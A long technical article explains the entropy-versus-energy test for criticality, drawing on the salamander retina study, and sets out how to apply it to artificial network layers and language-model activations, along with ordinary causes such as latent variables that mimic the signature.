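# Near-critical statistics in neural network activations as a test for fragile or poorly generalising states

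## The claim that neural populations sit near a critical point

A critical point is a setting of a system's parameters at the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. A bar of iron has one at the temperature where it stops being a magnet. Close to that temperature, the atoms influence one another over long distances, and fluctuations that average out at other temperatures become very large. Since the 1990s, some physicists and neuroscientists have argued that brains operate near a critical point, and over the past two decades they have looked for evidence in simultaneous recordings of many neurons.

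One line of this work requires little more than a count of how often each activity pattern occurred. The same count can be made for a layer of a trained artificial network, given a threshold that separates active units from inactive ones. If near-critical statistics in a layer were associated with fragility or poor performance on new inputs, they could serve as a warning sign computed from activations alone. Whether they are is an empirical question, and framing it properly requires knowing what the statistics are and what they showed in living tissue.

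The most complete case for this claim comes from the salamander retina. Tkačik, Mora and colleagues presented it in a 2014 preprint, *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, and PNAS published a revised version in 2015 as *Thermodynamics and signatures of criticality in a network of neurons*.

### From a list of patterns to an entropy curve

Suppose a recording of N neurons is divided into short time bins. In each bin, every neuron either fires or stays silent, so the population's state can be written as a string of N ones and zeros. There are 2^N possible states, and for a large population most of them never appear in the recording. Dividing the number of bins in which a state occurs by the total number of bins gives an estimate of its probability, P.

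The energy of a state is its probability on a logarithmic scale, E = −ln(P/P₀), where P₀ is the probability of the most common state. The most common state therefore has energy zero, and a state ten times rarer has energy ln 10, about 2.3. The word comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, in which probability falls exponentially as energy rises. Here the definition runs backwards, from probability to energy, and no physical energy enters into it. (The 2015 paper uses E = −ln P. That shifts every energy by the same constant and leaves all slopes alone.)

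The entropy S(E) is the natural logarithm of the number of states with energy at or below E. It differs from the entropy of information theory, which is the average of −ln P over the whole distribution.

In a mostly silent population, rarer states are also more numerous. There is one way for all N cells to be silent, N ways for exactly one to fire, and N(N − 1)/2 ways for two. So two tendencies compete in deciding what an observer will see. The chance that a randomly chosen bin shows a state with energy near E is the number of such states multiplied by the probability of each one. The number is roughly e to the power S(E), because in a large system nearly all the states below E lie just below it. The probability of each is proportional to e to the power −E. The product therefore goes as e to the power S(E) − E, and it is largest where the exponent stops rising:

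dS/dE = 1.

At this energy, written E*, a small step towards rarer states gains as much in numbers as it loses in probability.

The curvature of the exponent S(E) − E at E* determines how tightly observations cluster there. To second order, the exponent equals a constant plus ½S''(E*)(E − E*)², which gives a bell curve in E with variance −1/S''(E*), where S'' is normally negative. In a large system, S and E normally both grow in proportion to N, so S = N·s(ε), where ε = E/N is the energy per unit. Differentiating twice gives S'' = s''/N, so the variance of E is N/(−s''). The specific heat is the variance of log probability divided by the number of units, so it equals 1/(−s''), which does not depend on N. Because the spread of E grows only as the square root of N while E grows as N, almost every state seen in a large ordinary system has nearly the same log probability per unit, a property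 that information theorists call typicality.

As a check, suppose that N independent cells each fire with probability 0.1 in any bin. Silence is the most common state, and each additional active cell divides the probability by nine, so a state with K active cells has energy K ln 9. There are "N choose K" such states, and the logarithm of that number rises by about ln[(N − K)/K] with each additional active cell. The slope dS/dE is therefore about ln[(N − K)/K] divided by ln 9, which equals 1 at K = N/10, the usual number of active cells. The variance of E is 0.09N(ln 9)², so the specific heat is about 0.43 for any N.

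If the curvature s'' at E* shrinks to zero, 1/(−s'') diverges. The variance of E then grows faster than N and typicality no longer holds, so states of very different probability keep appearing however large the population becomes. In a physical system at equilibrium, a diverging specific heat of this kind marks a critical point.

The straight line S(E) = E is an extreme version. Its slope is 1 at every energy, so no energy is typical, and its second and higher derivatives are zero everywhere. States ten times rarer are exactly ten times more numerous. This is equivalent to Zipf's law, best known from word counts, in which the r-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/r. If states are ranked from most to least common, Zipf's law gives the r-th state probability P₀/r, so its energy is ln r. There are r states at or below that energy, so the entropy there is also ln r. Mora and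 Bialek set out this link in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010). They stressed that the condition is demanding, since Zipf's law requires S'' = 0 at every energy, while a conventional second-order phase transition requires it at only one.

A fictitious temperature T offers another way in. Take the distribution and rescale all its log probabilities, so that the probability of a state becomes proportional to e to the power −E/T. At T = 1 this is the original distribution. Lowering T exaggerates the differences between common and rare states, and raising it flattens them. If S(E) = E exactly, the total weight of states near energy E goes as e to the power E(1 − 1/T). Below T = 1 that weight falls with E, and the system freezes into its few most common states. Above T = 1 it rises, and rare states take over. The data sit exactly on the boundary. A finite population can only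 show a blunted version of this: a peak in the specific heat as T varies, which should grow taller and close in on T = 1 as N increases. (Away from T = 1 the specific heat is the variance of E divided by NT².)

The argument for criticality depends on how the entropy curve changes as the population size N grows. A straight curve at a single N is weak evidence, because criticality is a claim about the limit of large N. Tkačik and colleagues themselves warn that it is "much more than Zipf's law at fixed N".

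### The salamander retina

The retina suits this kind of study because it is nearly flat, so a grid of electrodes pressed against it can record a large share of the ganglion cells in a small patch. These cells are the retina's output neurons, and their fibres form the optic nerve. Mora and Bialek had reviewed an earlier analysis of 40 such cells, in which the peak in heat capacity sharpened around T = 1 as the group grew. That analysis also included an imaginary population of 120 cells, built by drawing correlations at random from the measured ones, and its peak was far higher. Mora and Bialek wrote that real recordings of 100 to 200 cells should settle whether the pattern would hold.

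Tkačik and colleagues recorded from the retina of a larval tiger salamander with an array of 252 electrodes while showing it a greyscale film of fish swimming in a tank. The film lasted about 20 seconds and ran 297 times, for roughly two hours in all. After sorting the electrical signals, they had about two million spikes from 160 cells that passed their quality checks and stayed stable throughout. They divided time into 20-millisecond bins and marked a cell as active in a bin if it fired at least once. Bins of 10 and 40 milliseconds gave substantially the same entropy curves.

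Even this much data is too little to estimate the probability of every state by counting. The population's information-theoretic entropy is estimated at about 0.15 bits per neuron, or 24 bits for 160 cells, which corresponds to about 17 million effective states, roughly a hundred times the number of samples. Most of the states observed in the full population occurred only once. About a thousand recurred often enough for counting to give a fair estimate of their probability.

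They therefore worked upwards from smaller groups. For each of a range of sizes N they drew 1,000 groups of cells at random, computed S(E) by direct counting, and averaged. Then they fixed a value of S/N, read off the matching E/N at each group size, plotted it against 1/N and extended the trend to infinite N. The extrapolated points fell on the line

S/N = (0.974 ± 0.021)(E/N) − (0.005 ± 0.003).

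The fitted line agrees with S = E to within about one error bar in slope and two in intercept. The fit is remarkable, but it is an extrapolation. With a thousand countable states, S reaches only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is an S/N of 0.04 for 160 cells. The extrapolated line runs to 0.2 and beyond, so direct counting supports its upper part only through data from much smaller groups of cells.

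To reach the rarer states the authors turned to maximum entropy models, which match chosen averages of the data and otherwise contain as little structure as possible. They matched three sets of averages: the probability that each cell fires, the correlation between each pair of cells, and the probability that K of the N cells fire in the same bin. The resulting model gives a state σ, a string of values σᵢ equal to 1 or 0, the energy

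E(σ) = −Σ hᵢσᵢ − ½ Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ − V(K),

up to a constant. The hᵢ set each cell's tendency to fire, the Jᵢⱼ couple pairs of cells, and V(K) adjusts for the total number active. For 120 cells, the largest population they modelled, this comes to more than 7,000 fitted numbers. That is a lot of parameters, though tiny beside the 2 to the power 120 possible states.

A model this large should be tested on quantities it was not fitted to. This one predicted correlations among triplets of cells and how the firing of one cell depends on activity in the rest. The energies it assigned to the observed patterns also followed the distribution it predicted, well into the tail of patterns that occurred only once in the experiment. This last check matters most here because the distribution of energies is closely related to S(E). Simulations used to count the model's states at each energy again gave curves that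 approached S = E as N went from 20 to 120. The balance between the rarity of states and their number held over a range of at least 0.2 in E/N, which for 120 cells is a factor of about 10 billion in probability.

Tkačik and colleagues also varied the temperature of the fitted models. They rescaled the energies, simulated the model separately at each T, and measured the variance of E. The specific heat had a peak, which rose and moved towards T = 1 as the groups got larger. Near T = 1, the total heat capacity grew faster than linearly with N. In a model of independent cells with the same firing rates, it grew exactly in proportion to N, as in the calculation above.

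In the supporting material, the authors dropped the term V(K) and matched only firing rates and pairwise correlations. The peak became much weaker and depended less clearly on N. They interpret this as a sign that better models show the effect more strongly, which is fair because the simpler model describes the data less well. The comparison also shows that a good part of the effect depends on how often many cells fire together, which any influence shared by the whole population would change.

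Temperature changes firing rates and correlations at once, so a second family of models was built to separate the two effects. All the interaction terms, Jᵢⱼ and V(K), were multiplied by a common factor, and the hᵢ were readjusted to keep every cell's firing rate at its measured value. A factor of 0 gives independent cells, 1 gives the model of the data, and 2 gives a population with some very strongly correlated pairs, whose common states cluster around a few prototype patterns. The entropy curve lay along the diagonal only when the factor was near 1. With weaker correlations it bulged at low energies, and with stronger ones it pulled away from the diagonal at high energies. The specific heat peaked close to 1, and the peak again rose and moved closer to 1 as N grew. This result resembles tuning more than any other in the study, because the signature fails in networks that fire at the same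 rates as the real one. However, the weaker and stronger networks are rescaled versions of a fitted model, and no retina has been shown to operate at those settings.

### What the authors inferred, and the objections they met

Tkačik and colleagues tentatively suggest how near-critical statistics might be useful to an animal. If the population's states have no typical probability, they span an enormous range of probabilities, and the current state alone can signal how surprising an event is. They suggest this may suit natural scenes, where common and very rare events both matter, though it is not an efficient code in the usual sense. Systems near critical points also respond very strongly to certain external signals and often have a wide range of time scales, either of which could be useful. They concede that it may be hard to tell which of these properties, if any, matters to the organism.

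The paper's second conclusion is that adaptation keeps the population near the critical point. Retinal cells adjust their responses to the statistics of their input. The signatures of criticality survived large changes of stimulus but disappeared in models with the wrong strength of correlation, so the paper argues that something must be holding the correlations near the right strength. If adaptation does this, an abrupt change in the stimulus should push the population away from the critical state for a while, which the paper proposes as a direct test. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on comparisons between different films and between real cells and altered models, rather than on measurements of the retina as it adapts.

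They also anticipated several ordinary explanations, of which overfitting is the simplest to check. For one fixed set of 100 cells, they refitted the model to random fractions of the recording, down to a tenth of it, with ten independent draws at each fraction. The peak in heat capacity stayed where it was, and its height varied by a few per cent. Separately, models fitted to 90% of the data predicted the remaining 10% as well as the data they had been fitted to, to within 1%. These results make it unlikely that the peak is an artefact of a short recording.

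At a fixed population size, independent cells with a suitably wide mixture of firing rates can imitate Zipf's law. But according to the paper, independent cells with the measured rates would produce the same state in two randomly chosen bins less than once in a billion times, whereas the measured proportion of matching pairs was about 0.04. Nearly all of those matches are between silent bins, since the whole population was silent in 21% of bins and 0.21 squared is 0.044. The comparison therefore rules out independence but tests little about the rest of the distribution. The faster-than-proportional growth of heat capacity is the better argument, because independent cells cannot produce it unless their firing rates follow a very peculiar distribution.

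The harder objection is that the film itself drives the correlations. But the specific heat still peaked when either a random flickering checkerboard (120 usable cells) or a uniform flicker of the whole screen (111 cells) replaced the fish film, and the peak still grew with N and moved towards T = 1. These inputs have very different correlations from the film and from each other. Overlap between the regions of the scene that cells respond to did not explain the correlations either. A standard model built from those regions predicted pairwise correlations almost unrelated to the measured ones.

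In the preprint, Tkačik and colleagues directly tested whether each cell responds to the film independently of the others. They shuffled the order of the film's 297 repeats separately for each cell, which preserves each cell's response to the film but destroys any further coordination between cells. The probability of complete silence fell from 0.2101 to 0.2000, with an error of 0.0009 on each figure, and the shuffled value never reached the real one in 100,000 random halves of the data. This rules out strict independence given the film, but it does not show that a model with such independence would lack a straight entropy curve. The shuffled value was within 5% of the real one, and Tkačik and colleagues acknowledge that cells of this kind might produce the same signatures. The 2015 version relies instead on correlations at fixed moments of the film. Some pairs of cells were more strongly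 correlated across repeats of a single moment than over the whole experiment, although with 297 repeats chance alone produces correlations of about 0.05.

A broader form of the objection, in which the shared influence can be any unrecorded quantity, still stands. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta argued in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) that such influences produce Zipf's law generically. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026), Carcamo and Lynn find that simple models fitted to 146 mouse recordings approach criticality as N grows, without any tuning.

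### Four things called criticality

The retina result concerns the statistics of simultaneous patterns. Its signatures are S(E) close to E and a specific heat that grows with N, and neither depends on the order in which the states occurred.

Avalanche criticality concerns how activity spreads in avalanches, which are bursts bounded by quiet. The branching ratio is the average activity at a later stage divided by the average activity at an earlier one. At the critical point this ratio equals 1, so bursts of all sizes occur and their frequencies follow a power law. Nautilus' *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?* (2019) recounts that John Beggs reported such bursts in slices of rat brain in 2003, and that critics later showed that random systems also produce power laws.

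The order-chaos boundary separates networks in which small changes to the input shrink from those in which they grow. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth or shrinkage from step to step, or from layer to layer in an artificial network. It is zero at the boundary.

The spectrum of a population's activity describes how its variance is divided among different directions. It lists the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix in descending order. In a power-law spectrum, the n-th eigenvalue falls roughly as a power of n.

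A network can have critical avalanches and be at the edge of chaos at the same time, and some theories connect the two properties. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) traces scaling laws in mouse recordings to networks close to instability, and notes that a network could in principle be both at that edge and at the avalanche point. But neither property implies the other. Dahmen and colleagues describe an edge-of-chaos criticality that involves no avalanches in *Two types of criticality in the brain* (2017). Kanders, Lorimer and Stoop showed in *Is cortical criticality unique?* (2016) that a simulated spiking network can have critical avalanches away from the edge of chaos. Because that result might have been specific to one model, Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues varied the connection strength across ensembles of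 networks in *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks* (2017). They found one avalanche-critical point, and it did not coincide with the edge of chaos.

The entropy curve is even further removed from dynamics. Shuffling the time bins of a recording, while keeping each bin intact, destroys the avalanches but leaves S(E) unchanged. Mora, Deny and Marre addressed this gap in *Dynamical criticality in the collective activity of a population of retinal neurons* (2014), observing that earlier evidence from fitted models had ignored the dynamics of the activity. The shuffle also leaves the spectrum unchanged, but the spectrum depends only on the variances of single units and the covariances of pairs, whereas S(E) depends on the probability of every whole pattern. Two populations can therefore have identical spectra but entropy curves of different shapes.

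## Computing entropy against energy for a network layer

To count the states of an artificial network layer, an experimenter must first decide what makes a unit active and which inputs will supply the variation. A retinal cell either fires or stays silent, and its response varies between showings of the same film, but a network layer produces real numbers, usually the same ones each time it receives the same input. The experimenter then follows the retina work by counting the states, plotting S(E), fitting a model where counting fails, varying the model's temperature, and repeating the procedure for several population sizes.

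### Choosing units and inputs

The easiest place to start is a hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A layer may have thousands of units, but the methods below handle only about a hundred, so the analysis needs a rule for choosing groups of units.

Units are usually chosen at random, which treats them all alike. The alternative is to start with neighbouring units and grow the group outwards. Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*, compared the two methods on a simulated retina and found that specific heat grew differently under each, so both are worth running on layers with a spatial layout, such as convolutional layers. Units in a fully connected layer have no spatial neighbours, and selecting them by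 activity or correlation instead biases the result. Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, found that favouring the most active and correlated cells raised the specific heat peak even in simulated networks whose activity died out quickly.

A third option, for artificial networks, is to train the same design at several widths and measure every unit in each layer. Simões and colleagues caution that subsampling one population is not the same as changing the size of the system. Training at different widths does change the size, although a wider network may also learn something different.

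In a standard forward pass, the probability of a state is the share of inputs that produce it, so S(E) depends on both the network and the input set. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (Song, Marsili and Jo, 2018) studied an exception, a deep belief network whose hidden units switch on at random with probabilities that depend on the input. A deterministic layer cannot have more entropy than its inputs. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018), networks received 512 equally common inputs, which have 9 bits of entropy. Their early layers stayed at about 9 bits, and deeper layers had less.

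Inputs can also have near-critical signatures. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) applied the same analysis to image patches of 8 to 50 pixels and found that S(E) was nearly a straight line of slope 1. Running the procedure on the binarised inputs is therefore a useful comparison, and it takes little extra work.

For a language model, one can record a state for every token (a word or piece of a word) or one state for each whole text, for example at its last token. A thousand texts of a thousand tokens each yield a million states by the first method but only a thousand by the second. However, neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their states are not independent samples. Word frequencies can also affect the result. At the embedding layer, each vocabulary item has one fixed vector, so the state counts are essentially word counts. These roughly follow Zipf's law, so the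 entropy curve can be straight before the network has computed anything. Recording one state per text avoids both problems.

### Turning activations into binary states

Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU layers. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, used it to turn each layer's response to an image into a string of ones and zeros. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) explains that this on-off pattern identifies a region of input space within which the network computes a single linear function. The paper also suggests that similar analyses may apply to GELU and ELU units, which are smooth approximations to ReLU, though these units still pass on a small negative signal below zero. A drawback of the zero threshold is that some units may be always on or always off, and so contribute nothing to the count.

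Setting the threshold at each unit's median works for any real-valued activation and makes every unit active half the time, which removes the quiet background state. If the units were independent, all 2^N states would be equally likely, every energy would be zero, and there would be no curve to plot. Median thresholds also require the most samples, because each unit can contribute a full bit of entropy.

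Setting each unit's threshold at a fixed quantile, so that only the top 10% of its values count as active, for example, makes the population mostly silent, like the retina's, and limits each unit's entropy to 0.47 bits. It also erases real differences in how often units are active. The thresholds should be computed on a separate set of inputs and then kept fixed. Recomputing them for each new input set would hide any overall shift in activity, which may be the change a warning signal is meant to detect. Since the threshold can change the specific heat, results at a single threshold are hard to interpret.

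Activity can be divided into more than two levels. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review, describes work on a worm whose neurons do not fire discrete spikes. The experimenters divided the signals into three levels and fitted a model to the frequency of each level and the probability that two cells were at the same level. Three levels preserve more of the signal than two, but they raise the number of possible states for N cells from 2^N to 3^N.

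Activations are harder to binarise in language models. Most of these models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Its coordinates vary continuously and take both signs, so zero does not mean "off". The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. If the model's normalisation steps treat them all alike, rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would change the binary states but not the model's output.

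A few coordinates also have enormous values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that these massive activations occur in very few fixed coordinates, on a few tokens, and stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers. Setting them to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm, so they behave like constants. Redesigning the stream may not remove them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 million and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier reappeared inside it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in image networks too.

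A single threshold based on the mean and spread of the whole layer would depend heavily on these few coordinates. Separate quantiles for each coordinate avoid this because they depend only on how that coordinate's values rank.

If every text begins with a fixed start marker, it is simplest to leave the marker out of the sample. In a model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before the marker, so it produces the same state in every text. If the texts are 1,000 tokens long, that state makes up 0.1% of the sample, which could make it the most common state and hence the zero point of the energy scale. Other tokens can also develop massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel of one feed-forward block controls whether these activations appear, which suggests a way to flag the affected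 tokens. One could also measure the hidden units inside a feed-forward block instead of the stream. If they are ReLU or GELU units, zero is again a sensible threshold.

### Counting states: a ten-unit example

Once every input has a binary state, count how often each distinct state occurs and sort the states by count. If the most common one occurs k₀ times, a state that occurs k times has energy ln(k₀/k). The entropy at that energy is the logarithm of the number of states that occur at least k times. Tkačik and colleagues use this cumulative count because it avoids having to divide the energy axis into bins. (Song and colleagues count only the states that share exactly the same frequency. Under that definition, Zipf's law appears as a power law with exponent −2, so the two kinds of plot are not directly comparable.)

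The table describes ten independent units, each active for 10% of inputs. It gives the exact energies and entropies, and the expected number of times each individual state occurs among 50,000 inputs.

| Active units | Number of states | Energy E | Entropy S(E) | Expected count per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17,434 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.20 | ln 11 = 2.40 | 1,937 |
| 2 | 45 | 4.39 | ln 56 = 4.03 | 215 |
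| 3 | 120 | 6.59 | ln 176 = 5.17 | 24 |
| 4 | 210 | 8.79 | ln 386 = 5.96 | 2.7 |

The curve begins just above the diagonal S = E and then bends below it. Its slope between successive points falls from 1.09 to 0.74 to 0.52. A Zipf list stays on the diagonal because its 11th, 56th and 176th states have energies of ln 11, ln 56 and ln 176.

Even with ten units, most states occur too rarely to estimate their probabilities by counting. States with four active units, for example, should each occur only two or three times. The reliable part of the curve covers 98.7% of the inputs but only 176 of the 1,024 possible states.

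Sorting the states by count introduces a subtler error. The ten states with one active unit are equally likely, but their counts will vary randomly around 1,937 by about 44, and sorting turns that variation into a smooth slope. Ranking the states on one half of the data and measuring their probabilities on the other half removes this effect.

Counting states in a trained layer can fail to give a useful curve because there are too many distinct states or too few. Mouton and Davel trained networks with 100 units per layer on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own state, and if every state occurs once, all energies are zero. In the last few layers of the deeper networks, all the images of a given digit shared one or two states. A handful of states with similar frequencies gives only a few similar energies. With 20 units per layer, the first layer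 had far fewer distinct states. Counting therefore works best for narrow layers or small groups of units, and at intermediate depths.

### What a limited sample can show

A set of M inputs can produce at most M distinct states, so the measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ M bits, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 inputs. Ten million inputs would raise the limit only to 23.3 bits, still below the 24 bits estimated for the retina. *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) points out that neither axis of the plot, energy or entropy, can span more than ln M, which is 10.8 for 50,000 inputs.

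A network may not be able to reach all 2^N states. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the average number of patterns in an untrained ReLU network is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. With 100 neurons and two input dimensions, the bound is on the order of 10,000 patterns. With 100 neurons and a 784-pixel image, it is far larger than 2^100, so it doesn't rule out any states.

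A set of 100 independent units, each active for 10% of inputs, has a true entropy of 46.9 bits. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, almost every state would be unique, so the measured entropy would be about 15.6 bits, or 0.156 bits per unit. That is almost the same as the retina's estimated 0.15 bits per neuron, but the match would be due entirely to the sample size.

The standard correction barely changes this. Its first-order form, given in *Complexity in animal communication* (2013), adds (m − 1)/2M to the estimated entropy, where m is the number of distinct states observed and M the number of samples. When every sampled state is unique, this adds half a natural unit, or 0.7 bits, to an estimate that is 31 bits too low. More elaborate estimators exist, but according to *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, those with very little bias can have very large statistical errors.

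If two randomly chosen inputs share a state with probability P_c, the entropy is at least −log₂ P_c bits. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* applies this bound to the retina. For the 100 units above, P_c is 0.82^100, or about 2.4 in a billion. Since 50,000 inputs form 1.25 billion pairs, about three pairs should match. Three matches give only a rough estimate, but they put the lower bound near 29 bits, almost twice the ceiling for direct counting. *Nonparametric Maximum Entropy Estimation on Information Diagrams* (2016) states that an entropy of H bits can be estimated from about 2^(H/2) samples, so 50,000 inputs would be enough to estimate an entropy of roughly 31 bits. The coincidence bound becomes loose when one state dominates. In the retina, matches between silent bins brought it below 5 bits. Even a good estimate of total entropy does not give the shape of S(E).

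Several symptoms point to undersampling:

- Most states occur only once.
- The measured entropy is close to log₂ M and rises by nearly one bit whenever the data double.
- Entropy per unit falls roughly as 1/N as the group grows, because the total is stuck at the ceiling.
- The curve ends in widely spaced steps, since rare states can only occur once, twice or three times, and S jumps at the last step.

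The simplest check is to halve the data and recompute the curve. Any part that moves noticeably should be discarded. Requiring at least ten occurrences per state keeps the random error in each state's energy to about 0.3. A second check is to hold out some inputs and see how many of their states already appeared in the main sample. If few did, the counts give little information about the layer's behaviour on new data. The held-out inputs must come from different documents, not later tokens of the same ones, and must not include altered copies of images in the main sample.

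### Fitting a model where counting fails

A maximum entropy model assigns a probability to every state, including those that never occurred in the data. The kind fitted to the retina is called a K-pairwise model because it matches the activity count K as well as single units and pairs. For 100 units, it has about 5,150 parameters.

For up to about 20 units, a computer can add up the probabilities of all the states exactly. Larger groups require Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random states from the current model. The fitting program compares the averages of these states with those in the data, adjusts each parameter in proportion to its error, and repeats with ever smaller steps. Simões and colleagues typically ran about 200,000 rounds, with 300,000 simulated states per round. They adjusted the pair couplings at half the speed of the other parameters to keep the process stable, and they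 did not fit the activity-count term V(K) for values of K that were too rare. Nonnenmacher and colleagues instead penalised large parameters and made V(K) vary smoothly, so that well-sampled values of K would guide the fit at poorly sampled ones.

This takes a lot of computing time. Nonnenmacher and colleagues stopped each fit when it reached a target error or after (N/100)² × 72 hours on one processor core. If every fit ran to that limit, fitting ten groups at each of six sizes from 20 to 120 units would take about 2,600 core-hours. Their fits for 100 units ended with an average error of 2.8% in the covariances, against a target of 0.25%, so the time limit probably stopped most of them. A sensible aim is to match the correlations to within their measurement error, as the retina fits did, because a closer match would only reproduce noise.

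Modelling only the activity count takes much less computation. In this "flat" model, all states with K of the N units active are equally likely, so each has probability P(K) divided by "N choose K". The whole entropy curve can then be computed from a histogram of K, for any population size. Nonnenmacher and colleagues also used a version with only two parameters, in which all units share one activity probability, redrawn for each time bin.

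The flat model is exact for the ten-unit example, where all units are alike. But in a trained classifier, classes may differ mainly in which units are active, and the flat model ignores this. When Nonnenmacher and colleagues applied it to their simulated retina, the specific heat curves had the right general shape but were substantially too high. The flat model's specific heat also grows under random subsampling for almost any correlated population. The model is useful for a first look, but a K-pairwise model is better for supporting a claim about a particular layer.

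Any fitted model should be tested in the same ways as the retina model, by checking it against triplet correlations and held-out inputs and by refitting it to part of the data. *Nonparametric Maximum Entropy Estimation on Information Diagrams* shows that naively estimating pairwise statistics from a small sample severely underestimates the maximum entropy.

Tkačik and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling to obtain S(E) from the model. The simulation steers away from energies it has already visited often, and it estimates the number of states at each energy from how much steering is needed to visit all energies equally. They used 20,000 energy bins for their main models.

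### Varying temperature and population size

The temperature sweep rescales the fitted model's energies, as in the retina work, and requires a new simulation at each temperature T. Nonnenmacher and colleagues used 31 temperatures between 0.8 and 2. The sweep also provides a check on the simulation. Dividing the total heat capacity by T and integrating from T = 0 to 1 gives the model's information-theoretic entropy. Integrating the same quotient from T = 1 to infinity and subtracting the result from N ln 2 should give the same entropy.

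The specific heat in the ten-unit example peaks at T = 0.92 with a height of 0.44, and the same is true for any number of such units. A peak near T = 1 is therefore not evidence of collective behaviour. Testing for collective behaviour requires measuring how the peak changes with N, which means repeating the whole analysis at several sizes, with several groups of units at each.

The states of a trained classifier may form separate clusters, one for each class, and a simulation that changes one unit at a time can get stuck in a single cluster, especially at low temperature. It would then underestimate the variance of E. Starting the simulation from observed states of every class and comparing the results would reveal this problem. Simões and colleagues did a similar check with random starting states and found that the starting point did not affect their results.

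Their study also tested the sweep on slices of rat cortex, grown on a grid of 60 electrodes, whose condition was known from their avalanches. Untreated slices had critical avalanches. Drugs that weakened excitation made the activity subcritical, so that bursts died out early, and a drug that blocked inhibition made it supercritical, with many bursts that spread across the whole network. Most subcritical slices showed no clear peak in specific heat, although one given only one drug did. In both the critical and supercritical slices, the peak approached T = 1 and grew roughly as a power of N, with exponents of 0.42 and 0.50 respectively, which agree within measurement error. Earlier experiments had found that supercritical slices respond to a much narrower range of stimuli than critical ones, so the sweep gave nearly the same result for two conditions that differ greatly in how well the tissue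 works.

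## Ruling out ordinary causes of the same statistics

Near-critical signatures can arise even in populations whose units do not influence one another. One ordinary cause is a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that affects many units at once, such as the brightness of an image. Another is random subsampling, which means drawing smaller populations of units at random from one fixed recording. Most measurements on a network layer involve both.

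### How a shared cause straightens the entropy curve

Suppose that N units are all active with the same probability p, and that p changes from one input to the next. For any single value of p the units are independent, so a particular state with K active units has probability p^K (1 − p)^(N − K). An experimenter who does not record p sees only the average of this expression over all inputs. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is exactly

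P(state) = 1 / [(N + 1) × "N choose K"].

There are "N choose K" states with K active units, so each one's probability is inversely proportional to their number. Relative to the silent state, which has probability 1/(N + 1), a state with K active units has energy ln("N choose K"), which is also the logarithm of the number of such states. For 100 units, a state with ten active units has an energy of 30.5, and S(E) at that energy is 31.3. S(E) is slightly larger because it also counts the states at lower energies and the mirror-image states with ten silent units, but the difference becomes negligible relative to E as N grows. The distribution therefore very nearly follows Zipf's law without any tuning.

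The values of p do not have to be equally likely. In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta derived the result for a general hidden variable. When N is large, p^K (1 − p)^(N − K) is a narrow spike centred on p = K/N, so its average over p depends mainly on the height of the spike. The energy of a state is therefore close to N·η(K/N), where η(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is the entropy of one unit that is active with probability r. The distribution of p adds only a correction that is small compared with N. The logarithm of "N choose K" is also close to N·η(K/N), so energy and entropy agree.

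The derivation requires the hidden variable to have a smooth distribution that does not depend on N and is broad compared with the spike, whose width shrinks as one over the square root of N. It also requires many more units than fluctuating parameters. In a calculation with 100 units, the hidden variable was half the log odds that a unit is active, and it followed a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it barely affected the units, all states were about equally likely, and Zipf's law did not appear. With standard deviations from 1 to 100, the states followed Zipf's law almost perfectly.

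A hidden variable can produce Zipf's law even when the units differ or interact. Schwab and colleagues simulated 200 units with different sensitivities to the hidden variable, and the log of probability fell with the log of rank at a slope of −1.012. Adding random interactions between the units gave −1.011. They also examined a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly, treating 40 successive one-millisecond bins as 40 units. Its firing patterns followed Zipf's law closely, and so did those of a simulated neuron with only a stimulus-driven firing rate and a short dead time after each spike.

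Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, reached the same conclusion by a simpler route that covers more cases. They start from an exact relation, which holds up to a constant:

S(E) = E + ln P_S(E).

P_S(E) is the probability density of the observed energies, smoothed over slightly lower energies. The entropy curve is therefore straight wherever ln P_S(E) changes little compared with E. The observed energies must be widely spread, but not necessarily evenly. When Aitchison and colleagues put half of the probability at a single energy, the curve had only a small blip. A gap with no states between energies of 10 and 20 distorted the curve badly.

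A latent variable spreads the energies out if it changes their average. At any one value of the variable, most states have nearly the same energy, which is close to the population's entropy at that value. To spread the energies, the variable must therefore raise or lower the entropies of most units together. A unit's entropy is greatest when it is active half the time, so in a mostly silent population, anything that increases activity everywhere raises these entropies. The spread of energies then grows in proportion to N, as does the range that a straight line has to cover.

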